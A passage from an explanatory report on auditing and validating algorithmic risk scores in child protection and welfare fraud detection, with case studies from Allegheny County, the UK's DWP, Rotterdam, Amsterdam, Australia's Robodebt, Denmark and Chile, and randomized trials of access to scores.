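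The county's main defense is that the alternatives are worse. Erin Dalton, then a deputy director at DHS, told the Associated Press (2017) that no predictor was perfect and that the researchers had built the best model they could from the county's data. NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* reports that Dalton later argued, as director, that nobody should have to make some 15,000 screening decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

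The 2024 summary supports this defense with a comparison from California. Researchers there built a model similar to the AFST and compared it with a risk form that caseworkers fill in by hand. Of the 7 percent of children the model ranked highest, 74.9 percent later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group the form identified. The model's group also had more repeat referrals and more substantiated allegations. All these outcomes come from the child protection system, so the comparison does not show whether the model or the form is better at finding children in danger.

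Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped to develop the AFST, similarly argue that policymakers should compare an algorithm with the human decisions it replaces, and they find that racial disparities fell after the county introduced the tool. The developers defend removal as a proxy mainly by citing the link between scores and hospital injuries. They also checked hospital visits for cancer, which maltreatment does not cause, and reported no strong correlation. But among non-Black children, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals, not far below the 1.89 for injuries. The cancer estimate is imprecise and there was no such link among Black children, so the result may be due to chance rather than a sign that the score reflects how families use hospitals.

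The county also commissioned an ethical analysis from Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) reprints it with the county's response. According to the county's web page on the AFST, Dare and Gambrill found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. They also noted that people may have no way to opt out of the databases it uses.

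The 2017 ethical analysis covers the tool's first version. The developers later acknowledged that they had overstated that version's AUC because they had allowed siblings to be split between the training and test data. This correction does not overturn the ethical conclusion, but to the extent that the conclusion rests on accuracy, it depends on evidence that the tool predicts harm accurately.

The Associated Press (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was scrutinizing the AFST over possible discrimination against families with disabilities, and that several people or groups had filed civil rights complaints the previous fall. It did not report a finding that the county had broken the law.

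The AFST remains in use. In late October 2026, the county described it on its web page as a support for screeners and supervisors, and said that DHS had helped other jurisdictions assess whether similar tools would suit them.

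## What audits of other welfare and child-protection tools found

Benefit agencies use scores to choose which claims to check and often describe them as predictions of fraud. Most auditors of these systems have had less access than the AFST's auditors did, but they have often been able to identify the label the scores were trained to predict.

### Fraud, error and claims worth checking

Fraud requires intent, which investigators have to infer. A claim is *incorrect* if the agency pays the wrong amount for any reason, including an honest mistake by the claimant or staff. Whether a claim is *worth checking* also depends on how much money is at stake, what the check costs and how much trouble it causes the claimant. A model can predict one of these constructs well and another badly.

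Suppose an agency has 1,000 claims from people with steady wages and 1,000 from people with irregular earnings. Fraud is equally common in both groups, but people with irregular earnings make more honest mistakes in reporting their income. A model trained on past incorrect claims flags 60 percent of the incorrect claims and 10 percent of the correct ones in each group.

| | Steady wages | Irregular earnings |
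|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 50 | 50 |
| Claims with honest mistakes | 50 | 250 |
| Correct claims | 900 | 700 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 30 | 30 |
| Honest mistakes flagged | 30 | 150 |
| Correct claims flagged | 90 | 70 |
| All non-fraudulent claims flagged | 120 of 950 (13%) | 220 of 950 (23%) |

An auditor who compares error rates using incorrect payment as the outcome will find the same rates for both groups. But if the agency treats a flag as a suspicion of fraud, honest people with irregular earnings are almost twice as likely to be suspected. The same model could be reasonable for an agency that only wants to correct its payments.

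### The UK's model for benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can wait up to six weeks for their first payment. Many ask for an advance, which they repay out of later payments. Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model to score these requests for risk. A member of staff decides whether to pay requests rated high-risk.

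DWP has described what the model predicts in several ways. Its public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the output as the "probability of UC Advance being fraudulent". But DWP said in response to a freedom of information request that the model flags a high risk of "incorrectness" (Currie and Spring, 2025, *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*). When DWP evaluates the model, it counts a referral as correct if staff then refuse the advance.

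Accounts of the training label also conflict. In a heavily redacted data protection assessment, DWP states that it trained the model on older claims that a fraud investigator had judged to be advances fraud or not. Coston writes in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that DWP's proxy was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which would include honest mistakes. DWP's assessment is more direct evidence about this model, at least for an early version. Coston's description fits the department's Housing Benefit model better.

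An investigator's finding of fraud is a more specific label than a refusal. Staff might refuse an advance because the claimant could not produce a document in time, and DWP would then count the request as fraud that the model had caught.

### Referrals and refusals by group

In February 2024, DWP compared how the model treated different groups, and it later released the analysis to the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but redactions hid which groups the model referred more often, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

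DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives fuller results for 2024–25. The table shows some of its ratios. The last column multiplies the other two to show how often a group's requests were both referred and refused.

| Group and comparison group | Referral by the model | Refusal once referred | Referral and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (against 35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
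| Aged 55–65 (against 35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Non-UK nationals (against UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples (against single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness (against no reported illness) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

DWP treats it as a good sign when a group's first two ratios are both above 1 or both below 1, so it was satisfied with the results for couples and for people who reported an illness. This rule is mistaken, as the results for couples show. The model referred couples' requests nearly as often as single people's, but staff refused the referred requests from couples only a quarter as often as those from single people. This suggests that the model overestimates the risk for couples.

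The rule also makes the result for non-UK nationals look worse than it is. DWP called their ratios inconsistent, but a refusal ratio close to 1 means that staff refuse requests rated high-risk at about the same rate for both groups. The more serious problem is that a refusal may not mean the same thing for both. Suppose staff refuse 30 of every 100 referred requests from each group, and 27 of the 30 refusals are for fraud among UK nationals but only 15 among non-UK nationals, with the other 15 for missing papers. The refusal ratio is exactly 1, so comparing refusals cannot show that the model finds fraud only a little more than half as often when it refers a non-UK national.

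For people aged 55 to 65, the figures indicate a fault even if refusals are a perfect record of fraud. The share of their requests that the model referred and staff then approved was at least 2.8 times the share for people aged 35 to 44. Currie and Spring quote a 2023 National Audit Office explanation for bias against older claimants, that fraudsters often say they are over 25 to get a higher payment. If that explained the difference here, staff should have refused these referrals at least as often as others, but they refused them less often.

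DWP concluded there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, but decided to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. Age was the only legally protected characteristic in the 2025 analysis, because too few of the referred claimants had answered the optional questions about the others, such as race.

### A control group without a measure of fraud

In its evaluation, DWP sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests along with the high-risk ones, without telling them the score or that a model made the referral. Most agencies could usefully copy this feature. A high score cannot directly influence staff's decisions, and the sample provides outcomes for requests the model would have let through, which reduces the problem of selective labels.

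DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. It says the sample combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This may mean that DWP sampled the same fraction of each group. It cannot mean that half the sample was high-risk, because the ratio could then be no higher than 2. Even if DWP did sample equal fractions, the ratio does not show how many referrals are mistaken. If staff would refuse 1 percent of all requests, they would refuse 2.9 percent of the referrals, and if they would refuse 10 percent of all requests, they would refuse 29 percent of the referrals.

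The department does not know how many requests for advances are fraudulent. Its most senior official told members of Parliament that it has no formal program of random inquiries to measure this (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). It estimates fraud in advances from wider statistics, and its 2024–25 estimate was between £0 and £60 million. Over three years, staff refused about 7,000 requests that the model had rated high-risk, directly saving less than £5 million.

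The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in the UK, looked into complaints that the model discriminated by nationality. DWP showed IMA staff classified information during a site visit. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model, and the IMA closed the case. This finding is compatible with the referral ratio of 2.27, since other inputs can be related to nationality, and checking a list of inputs does not test whether the score predicts fraud.

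### Reviews of Housing Benefit and Universal Credit

DWP also scores claims for Housing Benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay rent, and local councils review the claims with the highest scores. According to DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020), the model predicts whether a claimant's circumstances have changed. The claimant may have innocently forgotten to report a change, and a review can raise or lower the award.

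In a 2019 pilot with 16 councils, 64 percent of reviews of high-risk claims and 22 percent of reviews of medium-risk claims changed the award. DWP took this as evidence that the model was a good predictor and expanded the program. The campaign group Big Brother Watch later obtained data on three years of use. Its *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that only about one in three of the people councils reviewed were receiving the wrong amount.

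The fall from 64 percent to about a third is a failure of external validity. One possible reason is that councils reviewed many more claims than in the pilot and so went further down the ranking. At the pilot's rates, a mix of about one-quarter high-risk and three-quarters medium-risk claims would give one-third. The councils may also have corrected many of the worst errors early.

Big Brother Watch writes that the reviews affect hundreds of thousands of innocent people every year, but its own figures suggest a lower number. It puts the cost of needless checks at £4.4 million, which would pay for about 205,000 reviews in total at the £21.43 that DWP paid councils for each one. Being selected for a review is also different from being accused of fraud. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* tells claimants that selection does not mean the council suspects them. However,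 the council suspends the claim of anyone who does not complete the review within a month, so a needless review can still do harm.

DWP runs similar reviews of Universal Credit. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20 percent of the claims staff reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, against an expected 24 percent. DWP told one requester that it chose these claims by automation but not machine learning. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November 2026 DWP was testing an AI model to choose claims for review. If DWP trains such a model on the results of past reviews, the model will learn to predict incorrect claims, most of which may not be fraudulent.

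Wording also affects what Parliament can find out. In October 2026, a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and how many of those referrals staff had upheld. The government replied that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It gave no figures for referrals to staff for review.

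### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model that Rotterdam had used until 2021 to choose welfare recipients for investigation, along with its training data. The city presented the model's score as a person's risk of welfare fraud. The training labels came from more than 12,000 past investigations. The model's 315 inputs included caseworkers' impressions of people.

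Because the journalists had the model, they could change one characteristic of an invented person and recalculate the score. They reported in 2023 that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise the score, and that the model was little better than random selection at finding the cases it was meant to identify. The second finding concerns predictive performance, and it is damaging even if one accepts the city's label. The journalists could not tell from the data whether investigators had judged people correctly, or what they would have found among people they never investigated.

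Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that used 15 characteristics to predict whether a new welfare application was worth investigating. The city found that an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, so it reweighted the training data to even out the errors. In a live pilot in 2023, the errors became unequal again, but this time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city dropped it.

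Amsterdam later shared the model and its results with reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. Their 2025 account is evidence that equal error rates on past cases may not last when the applicants change. The correction also did not change what the label meant, so even a model with equal error rates would have been predicting what earlier investigators considered worth pursuing.

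### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not use a trained model, was supposed to measure how much the government had overpaid someone in benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each two-week period, but the tax office's records gave income over a longer period, often a year. If a person did not supply payslips or other evidence, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every two-week period.

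A simplified example shows how this creates a debt. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full benefit.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 |
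| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging causes no error if income is steady. It also gives the right total for someone on benefits all year whose earnings alternate between A$300 and A$700, because the benefit falls at the same rate throughout that range. The false debts therefore mainly affected people who had worked for only part of the year, as many benefit recipients do.

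Anyone who knew the averaging rule and the benefit rules could have found this error by working out an example like this one, without access to the software or its data. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it announced refunds of about A$721 million. A royal commission, which could compel evidence, reported in 2023 on how officials had let the scheme continue.

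### Child protection in Denmark and Chile

Danish researchers developed a tool called Decision Support to help caseworkers identify children at high risk of maltreatment. Moreau, Sinatra and Sekara gained partial access to it through a freedom of information request and published an audit in 2024. They concluded that it relied on inappropriate proxies for maltreatment, gave inconsistent scores and discriminated by age. They also found *information leakage*, which occurs when developers test a model with information it would not have when making a real prediction. Leakage makes a model look more accurate than it is.

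Comparing error rates between groups could have missed both the unsuitable proxies and the inconsistent scores. However, auditors with only partial access to an algorithm cannot measure how often its scores are wrong about real children. The auditors recommended that child protection services not use this kind of tool.

Chile's Childhood Alert System produced risk scores to help local offices decide which children needed help. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) reports that an external audit found the score relied on direct measures of poverty rather than safety and led to excessive intervention in poor neighborhoods. The ministry rejected the audit's results.

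Poverty may be a legitimate predictor of harm, so a list of poverty-related inputs is not enough to determine whether the Chilean score had discriminant validity. The auditors' case would be stronger if, among equally poor families, children with higher scores were in no more danger than those with lower scores.

### Language models in casework

Few researchers have published validity checks of the language models that social work agencies are starting to use. Some studies test whether a model can extract facts from child welfare records. Others ask caseworkers whether summaries of their notes would be useful, which does not test whether the summaries are accurate.

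Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large child welfare agency in Canada for *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*. The agency worried that it was keeping some families' cases open for too long, and it wanted to track the families' progress. Each family has a service plan with goals, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers used software to find recurring themes in the plans and in caseworkers' notes. They then used Llama 3.1, a language model they could run without sending private records elsewhere, to pick out the notes that contained information about the goals. They labeled the same notes by hand for comparison.

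The tools could help signal progress or gaps in a case, but they failed to detect developments that take a social worker's judgment to recognize. Workers most wanted help with those cases. The choice of what to measure is part of the difficulty. A note that a father missed another anger management session is relevant to his goal, but it is not evidence of progress. Agreement with hand labels shows that the model finds relevant notes, but a further check would be needed to show that those notes reflect how the family is doing.

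Llama 3.1 was released in 2024, and current models would probably interpret the notes more accurately. They would still be limited to what the caseworker wrote down. If caseworkers write more about families they distrust, a more capable model will reproduce that difference more faithfully.

### What auditors can test with different access

Access to these systems has ranged from almost nothing to the complete model and its training data.

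| What the auditor has | Examples | What the auditor can test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about the design | Robodebt's averaging rule; DWP's data protection assessment | Whether the label or formula matches the stated aim | How accurate the scores are |
| Totals or rates of outcomes | Housing Benefit reviews; DWP's 2025 fairness assessment | How often flags lead to the recorded outcome, overall and by group | Whether the recorded outcome is right |
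| All or part of the model | Denmark's Decision Support | Whether scores are consistent, and how they respond to a changed input | Accuracy for the people the agency scores |
| The model and its training data | Rotterdam | Performance on the label, and the effect of removing inputs | Whether the label reflects the intended outcome |

Documents are the weakest form of access, but they can show what a system predicts, which is the most basic thing to establish about it. They can be hard to get. Currie and Spring collected 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's fraud detection systems and found that the department had fully answered seven and partly answered 24. It usually argued that disclosure would help fraudsters. People who asked for the same document got different answers, and some received it only after a complaint to the information regulator.

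DWP's concern about helping fraudsters is reasonable grounds for withholding a model's inputs and their weights, but much weaker grounds for withholding its label. Knowing that a model learned from investigators' findings, and not from all incorrect claims, would not help anyone write a convincing false application. An agency could publish its label, its rate of mistaken referrals and the size of its control group while keeping the inputs secret.

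When an agency won't cooperate with an audit, auditors can talk to the people it scores. After Spain's interior ministry declined an audit of VioGén, which estimates the risk of further domestic violence, the Eticas Foundation worked with victims and reported that the tool underestimated the danger they faced. *The Fall of an Algorithm* also describes this case. Such evidence can reveal harm that the agency's own records miss. But people who agree to talk to an auditor may have had worse experiences than others, so auditors cannot tell from their accounts how often the tool is wrong.

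DWP's data protection assessment sets a 14-month limit on keeping the training data. The limit protects claimants' privacy, but auditors who arrive later may be unable to find out what data the model was trained on.

Even complete access to a model and its data does not give auditors a measure of the outcome the model is meant to predict. To test a fraud model, they would need a random sample of claims and investigators who do not know the scores and who record deliberate fraud, honest mistakes and missing documents separately. DWP already sends staff a random sample without the scores, so the main change for advances would be to record why staff refused each request.

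## Whether using the score improves decisions and outcomes

Investigators could show that a fraud score predicts fraud by judging a random sample of claims without seeing the scores, but this would not show that the agency makes better decisions with the score than without it. Workers may ignore the score, the agency may have nothing useful to offer the people it identifies, or the people at highest risk may not be those the agency can help most.

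Suppose a hotline worker would make decision D₁ with the score and D₀ without it, where 1 means investigate and 0 means don't. Y(0) is still the outcome without an investigation, and Y(1) is the outcome with one. If the score affects families only through this decision, it changes outcomes by an average of

E[(D₁ − D₀) × (Y(1) − Y(0))].

The score does not change a family's outcome if the worker would have made the same decision without it, or if an investigation would make no difference to that outcome. Accuracy therefore improves outcomes only if it leads workers to shift investigations toward families who benefit from them.

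In an invented example, 100 families each have a 60 percent risk of harm, which an investigation reduces to 55 percent. Another 100 each have a 30 percent risk, which an investigation reduces to 10 percent. If the county can investigate only 100 families and follows a perfect risk score, it prevents 5 cases of harm, compared with 20 if it investigates the lower-risk families. Counterfactual methods that estimate only Y(0) would rank these families correctly by risk and still lead the county to the worse choice.

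### One chain from prediction to outcome

Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators treat a new model as a change of policy and study each step from the prediction to the worker's decision to the outcome. They borrow the *program logic model*, a diagram from program evaluation that links an organization's resources and activities to its short-term and long-term goals. For a hotline, an evaluator would check whether the scores predict harm, whether seeing the scores changes workers' decisions, and whether children are safer as a result.

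The evaluator compares using the model with what the agency would do without one, which Liu and colleagues call the *bureaucratic counterfactual*. That might be workers' own judgment or a fixed list of priority groups. The evaluator also has to count the full cost of building and maintaining the model, since the agency could have spent the money on more investigators, for example.

A score may fail to change decisions, or the changed decisions may fail to improve outcomes. In one large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the best employment program for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System accurately predicts which students are likely to leave school, but Liu and colleagues report that an observational study by Perdomo and colleagues (2023) suggested weak or no effects on students' success.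 A teacher who learns that a student may drop out still needs to know why and have a way to help. At Georgia State University, by contrast, a six-year randomized trial of a data-driven advising program raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the data and the advising together, so it did not isolate the effect of the predictions.

An improvement in outcomes is not enough to establish that a score helped if other things changed at the same time. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67 percent after the state replaced judges' discretion with algorithmic risk assessment. Liu and colleagues caution that it is hard to separate the effect of such tools from that of the wider reforms that accompany them.

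### A randomized trial in Colorado

*Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports the strongest child welfare evidence, which comes from a trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the tool showed them scores for a random half of households and hid the scores for the rest. The sample contained 4,681 children. Households kept their assignment if they were reported again, so workers were never meant to see a score for a household in the control group.

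The model predicted removal from home within two years, like the AFST, but it did not use the current allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all the information behind the score. They did not have to consult the score, though they recorded it in their notes in at least 73 percent of cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to build an index of harm from six measures: urgent visits, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, substance exposure, intentional injuries and confirmed maltreatment. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.10 to just below zero. Visits for injuries fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, with a confidence interval from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent.

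These results are promising but fragile. The researchers chose the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. When they counted each hospital visit only once, the p-value rose to 0.10. The estimates have also changed between versions. In February 2025, *Better Together?* reported a 29 percent fall in injuries. The researchers have since corrected a statistical error that had made reductions in group disparities look highly significant. In the February 2026 version, those reductions are still large but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

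The tool helped workers choose better which children to investigate, even though they did not conduct more investigations or shift them toward children with high scores. With or without the tool, a child's score had almost no relation to the chance of an investigation. Children whom workers screened out with the tool later had less hospital-recorded harm than those they screened out without it. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the tool group, compared with 6 percent in the control group.

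Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider the new allegation. Workers with access to the score mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time more often in their notes, and nearly all of the benefit was in complicated cases. Workers may also have considered which families would gain from another investigation. Almost a third of the highest-scoring children had already had one in the previous year.

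The researchers cannot rule out that any prompt to think about family history would have worked as well as the score. Their one piece of evidence against this comes from the 11 percent of children in the treatment group whose workers tried to see the score but couldn't because of a temporary fault. These children did no better than the control group.

The choice of outcome mattered as much in this trial as it does in building a model. An evaluator who had used only the agency's own records would have concluded that the tool did nothing, because access to the score had no detectable effect on removals or repeat calls to the hotline. However, the trial had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15 percent change in removals. Repeat calls from the police, whose reports investigators often confirm, fell by 12.5 percent, while calls from education staff rose by 7.6 percent, but either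 change could be due to chance.

### Two more tests of access to a score

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Using the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for others. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

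The fall in referrals is encouraging, but some of it may not reflect children being safer at home. More placements in foster care could also reduce referrals, because those children no longer live with the families that callers might report. Hospital records would help settle this, as they did in Colorado.

A software limitation created a natural experiment in another large western U.S. county, which could display scores at its morning screening meetings but not at its afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared how decisions changed in the two sessions, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. When workers had access to scores, they investigated fewer low-risk referrals and more often chose a less intrusive type of investigation. The effects were small and did not extend to higher-risk referrals.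 They also faded over time, so a study of only the first months would have overestimated the tool's lasting influence.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 discretionary referrals from before and after the AFST was introduced in August 2016, because no one had randomized access to it. Before the tool, screeners chose to investigate referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving only White children. After its introduction, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points (standard error 0.7). Among referrals with similar scores and circumstances, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3.

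If anything else changed the gap after August 2016, this design attributes that change to the AFST. The researchers had a better comparison for removals, because state law requires an investigation of every referral that alleges abuse, whatever its score. Relative to the gap among those referrals, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, about half of its earlier size. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 3.5 points to almost no change.

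The high-risk protocol seems to account for much of the effect. Among referrals that scored 18 to 20, the racial gap in investigations fell by 6 percentage points, or 65 percent, and the reduction lasted. Across all referrals, the gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned.

A smaller gap could be bad for children if screeners achieved it by missing more cases of harm. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted a case as missed if screeners closed the referral and a judge removed a child within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of referrals involving White children, and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of those involving Black children. Unnecessary investigations, which they defined as those with no removal or no confirmed allegation, also became less common.

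The tool may have contributed little to the fall in missed cases. Among the abuse referrals that the AFST could not affect, the paper's figures imply that removals within six months fell from 5.8 to 4.3 percent for White children and from 10.7 to 8.6 percent for Black children. If judges were removing fewer children in general, fewer cases would count as missed even without better screening. This explanation is uncertain because removals within three months did not fall in the same way.

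The two researchers who helped develop the AFST disclose that they still work with the county. The county also commissioned an outside evaluation of the tool's first version. The evaluation suggested that screening became more accurate, especially for White children, but it had limited statistical power.

### When workers override the score

Cheng and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about race in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They compared the decisions of Allegheny County's screeners with those the AFST would have made alone, and credited the screeners with reducing the disparity.

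The two studies are compatible because they use different baselines. Suppose the racial gap in investigations is 11 points when screeners work alone, 15 when the county follows the tool automatically, and 8 when screeners use the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues would compare 8 with 11 and conclude that the tool reduced the gap, while Cheng and colleagues would compare 8 with 15 and conclude that the screeners did. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with automatic use is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the AFST to work without people. That comparison is still relevant to a county considering whether to make overrides harder.

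A technical fault in the AFST, which for a time showed screeners some incorrect scores, allowed a more direct test of overrides. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that screeners' decisions had moved closer to the scores after they began using the tool, but that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could read the allegation and the family's records themselves, so they had some basis for noticing when a score did not fit the case.

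This is good evidence that screeners did not follow the tool blindly, but limited evidence of how well they would handle larger errors, because the fault affected a small fraction of referrals and most of the incorrect scores were close to the correct ones. Overrides are a poor defense against a badly chosen label, because a score that follows a family's use of public services will match the records screeners check it against. Screeners also rarely find out what later happened to a family, except in some cases of death or near-death, so they have little chance to learn which overrides were mistakes.

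For legal and practical reasons, the Colorado trial could not include a group in which the algorithm alone made the decisions. Grimon and Mills therefore used simulations to make the comparison, and estimated that workers with the tool would do better than the algorithm alone. This supports letting workers disagree with the score, at least where they have information the model lacks.

### A million investigations

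*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) studies tools that agencies use after an investigation has begun. The data cover 1,028,074 reports in 121 counties across eight states. Nearly all the counties used Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which flags a child if the predicted chance of another confirmed case of maltreatment within a year is above 50 percent. A flag commonly leads a supervisor to review the file.

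Eiermann matched children whom agencies investigated in the year after a county adopted its tool with similar children from the year before. The share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points (standard error 0.2), or about 4 percent of the usual rate. It fell by 0.8 points for Black children and 1.2 points for Hispanic children, and did not change significantly for White children. Among the tenth of children at highest risk by Eiermann's own estimate, the share rose by 2.1 points. These children were more than twice as likely as those at lowest risk to come from families on public assistance.

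The large sample makes the estimates precise but does not prevent bias. When Eiermann left out the months around each adoption date, the fall for Black children disappeared. The changes in the ten risk groups also average a rise of about 0.3 points, although the overall estimate is a fall of 0.8. Eiermann matched each group separately, so the figures need not agree exactly, but the difference in direction suggests that the result depends on the matching.

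Eiermann also found that children were 1.3 percentage points more likely to have another confirmed case within a year after counties adopted the tools. But the same increase appeared when Eiermann reran the analysis as if each county had adopted its tool a year earlier, so it probably reflects an existing trend. The study therefore offers no sign that the tools prevented repeated maltreatment and no good evidence that they made it worse.

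A fall in confirmations could mean that caseworkers made fewer false findings or that they missed more real maltreatment. Eiermann says the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Why the results differ

The studies examined different decisions, gave workers different amounts of freedom, and measured different outcomes.

| Study | Decision the score informs | Consequence of a high score | Main outcomes |
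|---|---|---|---|
| *Better Together?* | Whether to investigate | None automatic | Hospital visits |
| Baron and colleagues | Which cases need closer scrutiny | Supervisors decide | Placements, services and later referrals |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Whether and how to investigate | Workers decide | Screening decisions |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Whether to investigate | Investigation by default | Racial gaps in investigations and removals |
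| Eiermann | Whether to confirm maltreatment | Usually an extra review | Confirmed maltreatment |

These differences explain some of the apparent conflicts. A default can change decisions directly, which may be why the AFST had its largest effect on high-risk referrals while the tool in the western county affected only low-risk ones. A tool for investigators cannot help children whose reports a screener has already closed. And a county that watches high-risk families more closely may confirm more maltreatment among them even while preventing some, so hospital visits can fall while confirmations rise.

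Local conditions matter too. Only 4 percent of the children in the Colorado trial were Black, whereas half of the referrals in Allegheny County involved a Black child. In Colorado, the tool seemed to remove a gap of 60 percentage points between the investigation rates of low-scoring Black children and other low-scoring children, but some groups in that comparison had as few as 23 children. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn other counties not to assume that the Allegheny results will carry over.

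### The claim about child deaths

The think tank FREOPP makes a much stronger claim on its website, that the introduction of predictive modeling in Allegheny County "has been associated with a 23 percent reduction" in child deaths and near-deaths.

FREOPP points readers to material from the Center for Safe and Stable Futures, which promotes these tools. A handout from the center lists a 23 percent fall in deaths and near-deaths among the general results of predictive risk modeling, then lists leading jurisdictions, starting with Allegheny County. A reader could easily have attributed the figure to Allegheny County, though that is only a guess about how the claim arose.

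Tracing the claim's sources does not lead to a study of deaths in Allegheny County. The county's commissioned evaluation examined accuracy, workload, disparities and consistency. Rittenhouse and colleagues say they do not address welfare outcomes beyond the child protection system. With no known study design to assess, the claim should not be cited as an effect of the AFST.

Comparing deaths before and after 2016 would not be enough to show that using the tool reduced them. Suppose a county recorded 60 deaths and near-deaths in the three years before it adopted a tool and 46 in the three years after, a fall of 23 percent. With numbers this small, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from a fall of about 48 percent to a rise of 13 percent. Changes in drug use, medical care or the way officials classify near-deaths could also affect the count. A convincing study would need many more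 cases and a comparison group, such as similar counties that adopted the tool later.

### Validity or usefulness

Messick and Cizek disagree about whether the consequences of using a score bear on its validity, so whether this kind of evidence belongs to validity depends partly on whose view one accepts. The Colorado trial favors Cizek's view that what scores mean and whether to use them are separate questions. The scores predicted hospital-recorded harm, which is evidence about what they mean, and access to them probably reduced harm, which is evidence for using them. But workers did not direct investigations toward high scores, so the reduction in harm does not confirm that the scores predict it. A summary of each family's history without any prediction might have helped just as much.

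Wisconsin's system is the reverse case. Its dropout predictions could be accurate even though its effects are weak. A school could get better results from the same predictions by offering students more help.

The effects of using a score bear on its validity when an agency's claim about the score includes them. A county that claims only that a score estimates a child's chance of being removed from home does not need a trial to support that claim. But if the county says the score identifies the children who most need an investigation, it is making a claim about benefit, which accurate predictions of risk cannot establish.

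A trial with three groups of families could test both the meaning and the usefulness of a score. Workers would see the usual records for the first group, a short summary of each family's history for the second, and the summary with the score for the third. Comparing the first two groups would measure the benefit of organizing the records, and comparing the last two would measure the benefit of the prediction. The county would have to measure harm with something other than its own decisions, as Grimon and Mills did.

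## Who carries out validity checks, and what rules require them

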